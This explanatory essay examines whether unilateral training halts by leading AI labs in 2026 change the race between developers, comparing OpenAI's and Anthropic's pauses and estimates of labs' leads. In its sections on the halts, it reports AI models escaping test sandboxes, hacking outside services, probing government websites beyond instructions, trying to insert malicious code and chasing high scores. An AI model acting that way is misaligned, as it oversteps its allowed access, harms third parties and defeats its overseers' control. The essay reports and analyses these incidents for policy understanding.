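# Whether a unilateral halt by leading AI labs would change the race between AI developers

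## What a halt is, and what it could change

A unilateral halt is a decision by one artificial intelligence (AI) developer, or by the few leading ones, to stop some or all of their advanced work without waiting for others to stop. The leading labs, as these companies are called in the field, are American and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Chinese labs are some months behind. The labs compete for customers, researchers, chips and investment, and a strong new model from one puts pressure on the rest to match it. Whether a halt would change this competition, or only remove the halting lab from it, depends a good deal on which work stops and which labs stop it.

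### How developers make a frontier model

The frontier consists of the most capable AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, describes how developers build such models. In pretraining, the stage that uses the most computing power, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a neural network. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of its connections (its weights). Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

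Post-training then shapes this base model for use. It includes further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, for instance by checking whether a piece of mathematics is correct. Post-training can be quick. It took 13.3 days for the largest of the open *K2-Horizon* models (2026), including 4.7 days of reinforcement learning. A lab that has stopped pretraining new models can therefore keep improving a finished base model for some time.

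The developer alternates between testing and post-training until it is satisfied with the results. It then usually uses the model inside the company, which is called internal deployment, before selling access to outsiders or publishing the weights. Anthropic appears to have used Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before release, and OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

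A lab can stop at any one of these points and leave the others running, since staff can use a finished model while the next training run waits, and a training run can proceed without customers. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*) and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause in release keeps a model from the public and from rivals who might copy its outputs, but it does not hold back the frontier of AI capability, because the model already exists and the lab's own researchers can use it.

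A halt on releases would not remove the dangers that arise before release. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that thieves could steal the weights of a model in internal use, that its developers could misuse it, and that a sufficiently powerful model might escape control before its training is complete. She proposes checkpoints at which the developer must make a positive case for safety before moving to the next stage. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, distinguish between restrictions on training, post-training and inference (running a finished model). They note that once someone has trained a dangerous model, limits on running it become more important and limits on training less so.

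The programmer Jeremy Howard proposed a halt of a single stage at a single lab, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted in June. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else had access to it. By definition, Howard argued, the frontier would then not advance. That seems too strong. A follower equipped with the best model could use it to build a better one, and the ban would then pass to the follower, but only after the frontier had moved. (Howard was not recommending a slowdown. He was pointing to what a lab that wanted one ought to do.)

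### Halting, pacing and waiting

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the word more loosely and includes a temporary pause among the tools of pacing. Its main proposal would require a lab to spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. A halt would be the extreme case of this rule, with the customers' share raised to 100%.

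A waiting period is narrower than either. It is a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to build more capable ones. Meanwhile, the developer can test the model, sell it and train other models with older tools. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks for legislation with speed limits of this kind. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the suggested length as 60 to 90 days at first, for models significantly more capable than those before them. The AI Futures Project had earlier floated a stricter version, in which only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier could assist with AI research.

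Halts also differ in what triggers them. Several companies have promised to stop under certain conditions. In a policy reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached a critical level of risk that the company could not reduce. This would be a unilateral halt, because it would depend on the danger of Meta's own model and not on what its rivals did. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark instead offered to join a coordinated halt, saying they expected that the company would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

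Favaro and Clark think a coordinated pause would take several well-resourced labs in several countries, all stopping under the same conditions and able to check on each other. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that kept training in secret could take the lead. A government can avoid some of these difficulties at home by ordering a halt, and the AI Futures Project believes the US government could do so with almost no preparation. A single lab could pause without anyone's consent. Favaro and Clark concede that such a pause "is achievable immediately", but they expect it to accomplish much less, since "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they want.

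### One lab, all the leading labs, or a country

Much of the disagreement about unilateral halts comes from mixing up three cases. If one lab stops, its nearest rivals are other American companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The lab's customers can switch to a rival within days, and researchers who dislike the halt can join one.

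If all the leading US labs stop, those rivals stop too, leaving smaller American developers and foreign labs, above all Chinese ones. These followers are further behind and can no longer learn from new American models. A halt by all the leading labs would be hard to arrange, though. Each lab might stop for its own reasons, but competitors who agree to hold back may face legal trouble. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for this reason.

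A halt by a whole country also covers smaller developers and start-ups that do not yet exist, so a researcher at a halted lab cannot simply continue the same work at another lab in that country. The halt is still unilateral internationally, because it does not bind developers in other countries.

A "unilateral" halt can mean a halt by one lab or by one country. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses "unilaterally" for one lab slowing down while other labs race on, and a few paragraphs later uses "unilateral slowdown" for one by the United States that would let China take the lead. Estimates for one case do not apply to the other. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, but a single American lab that stopped for a year could expect its domestic rivals to pass it long before the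 year was over.

### Three meanings of changing the race

People who say that a halt would or would not "change the race" may mean any of three things: who is ahead, how fast the frontier moves, or how much risk each developer accepts to keep up. Developers accept more risk when, for example, they cut tests short, put off security work, or hand research to a model that nobody has examined properly.

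If one of three equally capable labs stops for six weeks while the other two carry on, the order changes because that lab is now six weeks behind. The frontier moves as fast as it would have anyway, since the other two labs are moving it. Those two are still level with each other, so they have the same reason to hurry. The result is nearly the reverse when the lab that stops has a large lead. A lab six months ahead that stopped for two months would still be first, but advances at the frontier would come two months late.

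Developers can come to accept more or less risk even if the order and speed of the race stay the same. Amodei holds that safe practices spread because recruits care about them. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few such messages other companies become much more interested in that practice. This is his own account, and it concerns practices that require a smaller sacrifice than a halt. It is just as easy to imagine a rival skipping a round of tests to take the lead when the leader stops.

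A change in the order of developers can also change the risk, depending on which lab halts. If the most careful lab halts and a careless one takes the lead, the most advanced AI will be developed less carefully, even though no developer has changed its habits. Favaro and Clark warn that a slowdown which lets "the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe.

### Why a few weeks matter more in 2026

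Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models. Favaro and Clark reserve the term for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself, which they say does not exist yet. Amodei treats it as a spectrum, with models that write code for filtering data at one end and the fully autonomous system at the other. The wider sense is more useful here because labs are already some way along the spectrum.

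According to figures from inside Anthropic, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a recurring test, Claude has to make a program that trains a small AI model run faster while still passing its checks. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Favaro and Clark warn that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. In March, the company polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the newest model as they would have without AI. Favaro and Clark suspect that this estimate was also somewhat high.

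Such a feedback loop makes a delay of a given length matter more the later it comes. Suppose two labs are six weeks apart and the speed of progress at both doubles every six months. After a year they are still six weeks apart, but the gap in capability has quadrupled, to about 22 weeks of progress at the original speed. A lab that stops for six weeks at that point gives up far more progress than it would have at the start. The faster pace is also a reason to slow down, because a week spent studying a model before it helps to build the next is worth more when the next one will be a larger step.

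The stage at which a lab halts also matters. If it postpones a pretraining run but keeps using its best model for research, AI continues to speed up AI research. Lifland therefore expects a two-week waiting period, maintained throughout the acceleration, to delay dangerous capabilities more than a single six-week postponement of pretraining.

People disagree about how strong the loop will become. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. The critics in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* doubted the company's warning. Favaro and Clark themselves discuss the objection that people still choose which problems to work on, and that this may be the part that matters. They also report that once Claude was writing most of the code, the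 company's engineers could not review it fast enough. If obstacles like these persist, progress will not keep doubling its speed, and the amount made in six weeks will stay closer to what it is now. But Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Labs that believe this will expect a halt to set them back further.

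### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 statement

The first widely known call for a halt came on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 31,000 people signed, asked all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The letter therefore proposed a coordinated halt, and only to the training of more powerful models.

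According to the Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, AI companies continued to accelerate development and invested vast sums in infrastructure. Amodei still thinks the proposed pause made little sense at the time, because studying the weak models of 2023 would have revealed little about the dangers of strong ones. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he thinks an extra year or two spent studying the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

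On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them eventually signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They wrote that the world may need the option to buy time, but that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to help build the tools that a slowdown would require, as Nolan (2026) also reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

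*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the* (thezvi, 2026) reproduced a count from the first evening that put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though senior people were heavily represented. The statement is good evidence of how the race feels to those who run it, but weaker evidence of what rivals would do if one lab stopped, which none of the signatories could know. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to begin designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government became involved. Four months later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed its next training run.

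## The training halts of 2026 and what rivals did

Anthropic's delay in November was the fourth halt of 2026 at a leading lab, counting OpenAI's overlapping stops in July and August as one. Anthropic had also paused some of its training in the summer, and OpenAI had stopped again in September. Each halt covered only part of a lab's work, and the first three were short. But they are the best direct evidence of what rivals do when a leading lab stops, because the open letter of 2023 led to no pause that anyone could study.

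### OpenAI's slowdown in July and August

In July, several OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, lists what the company had stopped since the July incident.

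Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of executing code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could restart.

On 7 August OpenAI announced a second reason for caution in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It could not rule out "critical" cyberattack capabilities in Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the July incident. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model is critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The framework required the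 company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This part of the slowdown therefore fulfilled an earlier conditional promise, much like the one Meta had made about critical risks.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company gave no dates for the pause, but it was over by 18 August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then, and it had set no start date. OpenAI first wanted to study how models behaved in smaller runs, check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend and accepts human oversight.

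OpenAI halted part of its post-training and part of its internal use of finished or nearly finished models, but it announced no stop to pretraining. During the halt, it continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, along with some work on Astra that met the new security requirements. It moved its safety and alignment research into the new environments first so that this work could restart soonest.

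OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave a figure only for monitoring, which takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being watched. The company does not intend to bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Very short halts have thus become a routine part of training at OpenAI, and they may add up to some delay over the course of a year.

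Astra itself was not held back for long. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 4 September that OpenAI was still changing the published test results for the model, which it had already launched. The launch therefore came at most four weeks after the announcement of 7 August. Without knowing OpenAI's planned release date, it is hard to say how much earlier Astra would otherwise have come out.

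### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic at first said that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (19 August 2026). Axios added that both companies were taking precautions, such as releasing models to selected partners first, but that "neither is stopping".

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the pause followed two incidents made public in late July. In one, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

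Anthropic's disclosure that it had paused some of its training for "several weeks" is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that its guardrails prevented the need for such a stop. The disclosure came only about a fortnight after OpenAI's post of 18 August, so the pause had probably begun before Anthropic made that statement. Anthropic may have meant that the guardrails had become good enough by then. An outsider who tried in mid-August to find out how Anthropic was responding to OpenAI's halt would have concluded that it was carrying on as usual, and would probably have been wrong.

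The two labs also made similar changes. Nolan describes a new system at Anthropic that scans a model's actions, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. The company cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Both companies also asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to review their incidents.

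OpenAI launched Astra, by then called GPT-6 Astra, around the same time as Anthropic's disclosure. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand was so high that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI was already testing Astra for dangerous skills in early August, weeks before Anthropic said anything about a pause, so the dates do not support reading the launch as a rival taking advantage of a halt.

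Siddiqui also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. A few days later, Altman publicly supported pacing AI development. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports him saying that the shift of focus to safety would have a downside but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

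### OpenAI's eleven days in September

OpenAI's second halt was shorter but in one way went further. On 25 September the company disclosed that over the summer its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later it announced that it had paused training of its latest models (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

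The government websites were probably not the main cause of the pause, although OpenAI's announcement made them look like the cause. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which would mean it stopped on about 20 September, several days before OpenAI announced anything. In November, Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that the company had since linked the pause to an AI agent that escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems.

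KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI said it had resumed both reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced models. Both had evidently stopped, so this halt, unlike a delay in pretraining or release, seems to have deprived OpenAI's researchers of much of the help they got from its newest models.

OpenAI continued its commercial work during the halt. It held its annual developer conference on 29 September, as a photograph in Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) shows. Before resuming, the company tightened its security and cut its frontier training off from the internet. It did not announce this until 23 October, about three weeks after training resumed.

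The US government did not try to extend the halt to other labs. According to Condon, President Donald Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. By then, both Altman and Amodei had called for a slowdown.

### Anthropic's delay from November to January

Unlike the other halts, Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run did not follow an accident. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says the company had neither suffered an incident nor had a credible concern about one. He explains that it moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment.

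Along with the delay, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for new frontier models, Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. This is at most a quarter of the length that Amodei suggests for legislation. Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, according to RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post. This could slow the company for longer than the delay if the researchers do not move back in January.

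Amodei does not see Anthropic's delay as the start of a full stop, and the company's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. He still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the time and computing power on post-training them anyway. Jacob Young replied that using a public statement as cover for racing ahead would be outrageous enough for an employee to expose it. That is a fair point about deception, but it does not quite answer Archimedes. A company can postpone a run in good faith and still lose less than six weeks, because its chips and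 researchers have other useful work to do. How much time Anthropic lost depends on how soon it could otherwise have started the run, which only Anthropic knows.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that society should limit how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become relative to people, but that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". According to Constantin, they want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and want labs to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

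OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have reached similar conclusions at about the same time, but only Anthropic attached a delay in training to them. Although the timing of OpenAI's proposal suggests an answer to Anthropic, the company is unlikely to have written all of it in a few hours. The proposal would measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had already put this idea forward the week before.

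### The four halts compared

| Halt | When the public learned of it | What rivals did | What rivals said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August: two weeks of reinforcement learning, the largest planned run and much work on Astra | 7 and 18 August | Anthropic had probably paused some training as well, without saying so. No other leading lab had disclosed a pause by 2 September | Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause |
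| Anthropic, summer: training of unreleased models, for several weeks | About 1 September, after the event | OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 4 September | Altman discussed a coordinated pause with OpenAI's staff, but is not known to have cited Anthropic's |
| OpenAI, about 20 September to 1 October: training and internal use of its most advanced models | 25 September, partway through | No lab is known to have stopped in response | No known response |
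| Anthropic, November to January: pretraining of the next model | 30 November, with at least a month to go | OpenAI proposed shared limits on the same day. No lab is known to have postponed training by early December | OpenAI is not known to have cited the delay |

Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese labs are almost absent from this record. Nolan called Anthropic the second of the leading labs to reveal a pause, so the rest had not revealed one by 2 September, and none is known to have done so since. They may have carried on, or they may have stopped some work without announcing it, as Anthropic did in the summer.

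### Imitation or a common cause

OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, may have paused that summer because OpenAI had, or the two labs may have stopped independently for the same reason. If Anthropic was imitating OpenAI, its pause should have begun after news of OpenAI's, and it would have had some reason to mention OpenAI's pause. If the labs stopped independently for the same reason, they should have run into similar trouble and responded in similar ways, whatever each knew about the other.

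Most of the evidence points to a common cause. Anthropic attributed its pause to its own incidents, and in August it told reporters that its guardrails made it unnecessary to do what OpenAI had done. It began moving engineers to security in April, three months before the Hugging Face incident. According to Nolan, both companies traced part of the problem to their reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had kept believing it was in a simulation despite seeing evidence to the contrary, and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete its task. Redwood Research, an outside group that examined OpenAI's agents, likewise concluded that they were pursuing a high score and had no longer-term scheme.

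The similar remedies are weaker evidence. OpenAI described its monitoring system two weeks before Anthropic described its own, so Anthropic could have copied some of it, but the two labs had the same problem and could just as well have built similar tools independently.

Accidents alone do not explain which labs stopped. According to Axios, the incidents that led up to August had occurred at every major AI lab. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions that Meta had reported similar escapes during internal testing. Yet only OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a pause. Perhaps their incidents were more serious, since both involved outsiders. OpenAI's models hacked other companies, and models tested by the UK institute tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Public embarrassment may have mattered as much as the danger. Meta did not announce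 a halt, even after its own incidents and its two rivals' pauses.

The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* also influenced both labs. It appeared on 28 July, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked whether the pauses were a success for the statement. Nolan reports that some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of it. But OpenAI had begun restricting its models immediately after the Hugging Face incident, and its framework already required it to slow down work on Astra. The statement may have made the pauses easier to announce, because many of the people who would have to put up with them had signed it.

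Labs may imitate each other's announcements of halts. Anthropic kept its pause private for weeks and disclosed it after OpenAI's had been widely reported. Nolan saw the two companies as competing to appear more attentive to safety, though neither wanted to slow down enough to lose customers to a more capable rival. This competition could lead labs to accept less risk without much changing the order or speed of the race. Its effect is limited, however, because a lab can appear more attentive to safety than its rival with a short halt and a persuasive blog post.

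There is better evidence that less demanding unilateral steps can spread. Amodei writes that Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like that of employees. The White House later advocated similar steps for the whole industry in an accord on superintelligence. It is unclear whether Anthropic's example prompted this, because Amodei had also been arguing publicly for the measure.

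Anthropic's delay in November should be easier to interpret, because no incident at the company explains it. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, observes that OpenAI had already been forced to slow down by about the same amount in the autumn. If that made Anthropic less worried about falling behind, then OpenAI's halt made it easier for Anthropic to halt too, though neither lab intended this. The labs would be in roughly the same order afterwards, and both would have spent more time on safety.

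The numbers fit this idea only loosely. OpenAI's two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September come to 25 days, against at least 42 for Anthropic's delay, and Anthropic had already paused for several weeks in the summer. The totals would be closer if OpenAI's included the time its largest planned run spent on hold, but OpenAI has not made that figure public. Adding up days is also crude, because a week without reinforcement learning and a week without pretraining do not slow a lab's progress equally. Amodei does not give OpenAI's slowdown as a reason for Anthropic's delay.

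### Why rivals had little chance to respond

A rival can respond only to a halt that it knows about. OpenAI described its two weeks without reinforcement learning only after they had ended, though it had announced the restrictions on Astra earlier. Anthropic also disclosed its summer pause only afterwards. In September, OpenAI announced its halt about six days before it ended, without saying when it would resume. Researchers talk to friends at other labs, so rivals may have known more than the public did, but another company is unlikely to have reorganised its training within a week because of such hints.

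The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is the only halt in 2026 that gave rivals an approximate end date and more than a few days' notice. That makes it the first reasonable test of whether rivals reciprocate, though the test had hardly begun by early December.

Even a rival that wanted to respond would have needed time. A lab in the middle of a pretraining run has little reason to interrupt it because a competitor has stopped for 11 days, and it cannot do much in that time to speed up its next model. Most of what a lab releases during a short halt elsewhere results from decisions it made long before, so release dates can be misleading. Astra, for example, launched just after Anthropic disclosed its pause, but OpenAI had itself been slowing down before the launch.

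Outsiders mostly can't see the decisions that would show how a rival responded to a halt. A lab that raced ahead might start a large training run sooner, cut its safety tests short or give an unreleased model more research to do. A lab that reciprocated might postpone a run that nobody outside knew it had planned. In August, Anthropic was probably holding back its unreleased models while the press reported that it saw no need to slow down. Observers could make a similar mistake today about Google or a Chinese lab, by missing either a slowdown or an acceleration. No rival is known to have reciprocated or sped up because of a halt, but this is only weak evidence that rivals will not do either.

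The terms of the halts gave rivals little reason to halt too. OpenAI said it would resume when its own safeguards were good enough, and Anthropic set its own standard and a provisional date for resuming. Neither offered to extend its halt if others stopped. A rival that paused in September would have got nothing in return from OpenAI, which might have resumed the following week.

### What the halts cost

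OpenAI says it paused in September "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. It said this while arguing that shared rules are needed so that cautious labs do not fall behind. The company has an interest in stressing its losses, because the case for shared rules is stronger if caution sets a lab back. It did not say how many customers, how much revenue or how many weeks of progress it had lost.

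The September halt probably hurt OpenAI's research more than its sales. Shortly before it, OpenAI was turning away new subscribers to its most expensive plan because it didn't have enough computing power. A company in that position can use some of the chips freed by a stopped training run to serve existing customers. Lost research time is harder to make up, especially if OpenAI's staff also went without their best models for 11 days.

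OpenAI also had no reliable way to find out whether other labs were applying comparable standards to their own training. It may have lost little ground if they were, but if they were not, it fell up to 11 days behind because it took more care. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a related criticism of the summer pauses. He told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and that companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent further incidents.

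Both labs called for coordination after their halts. When Anthropic disclosed its summer pause, it urged the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of pacing development together as soon as possible. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is similar, but Constantin points out that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

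## The lead, and how fast it shrinks when the leader stops

The lead is the time a follower would need, at its usual speed, to reach the leader's present capability. It sets a rough limit on how long a lab can halt and still be ahead when it resumes. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require knowing what every lab has in development. Analysts estimate it from test scores and release dates, and developers offer their own estimates.

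### From test scores to months

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into a single scale on which models of different years can be compared. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on this index in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing the gap by the yearly rise turns points into time:

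lead = (174 − 169) ÷ 14 = 0.36 years, or a little over four months

The result is sensitive to each of the three numbers. If the gap were off by two points in either direction, the lead could be as short as two and a half months or as long as six. Epoch has also published more than one score for GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166, which would extend Fable's lead to almost seven months. Epoch has since adopted a statistical method that gives better-justified estimates of the uncertainty, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

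How long the lead lasts after the leader stops depends on how fast the follower improves, but the 14 points a year is the frontier's rate. A follower that usually gains only ten points a year would need six months to make up five points.

An analyst can measure the lead without the scale by counting the time between the leader's release of a model with some ability and a follower's release of one that matches it. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on several tests, in January 2025, so DeepSeek was about four months behind on that ability.

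But labs have a capability before they release it. OpenAI, for example, was testing GPT-6 Astra about a month before launching it. A lab that tests its models for longer therefore looks further behind than it is. Release dates may soon become less useful for judging Anthropic's position, because it has paused the general release of new frontier models and its public models may fall well short of its best.

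Developers know about their own unreleased work but much less about their rivals. They also have reasons to skew their estimates of the lead. A chief executive may prefer to describe the race as close when seeking shared rules, or the lead as comfortable when raising money.

### A four-month lead that lasted about a week

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. By 17 November, Epoch had found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. OpenAI can't have made four months of progress in eight days, so it must have had the new model, or most of it, when Fable came out. The calculation above therefore measured the gap between Anthropic's newest public model and OpenAI's previous one, which is weak evidence of how far apart the two labs were.

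Leads measured on an index rise and fall with every launch. They are largest on the day the leader releases a model and may vanish when the rival releases one, even if both labs are advancing at a steady rate. An average over several releases is a better guide to how long a lab could stop without losing its lead, but it still leaves out whatever the labs haven't made public.

A little evidence on the size of the hidden part comes from a METR chart that scores Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on a similar index. Two unnamed models differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models with the same dates. dprkay (2026), a commenter writing in *dprkay's Shortform*, guessed that each pair came from the same pretraining run, and converted the difference into about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend of 29 points a year. At half that pace, the same difference would equal six weeks,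 so even an outsider who sees a secret model's score has to assume a rate of progress to convert it into time.

A single score also doesn't show what each model is good at. When GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall, Lee found that it led in mathematics with 170 but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Software engineering is probably the more important of the two in a race where AI models help build their successors.

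Later tests conflict in much the same way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were level on the index. Yet in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but called it bad at software engineering. On this evidence, Anthropic may have led in some kinds of work in late November, but nobody could say by how many weeks.

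### The gaps at the end of 2026

In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Both figures are upper limits, so the usual gap between American labs could be much shorter. The events of November suggest that the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is close to zero.

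Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones have fallen considerably within a year. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a market research group, put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous 12 months. The gap narrowed after GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu, topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which models carry out programming tasks on their own. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) had also described China as closing the gap a few weeks earlier.

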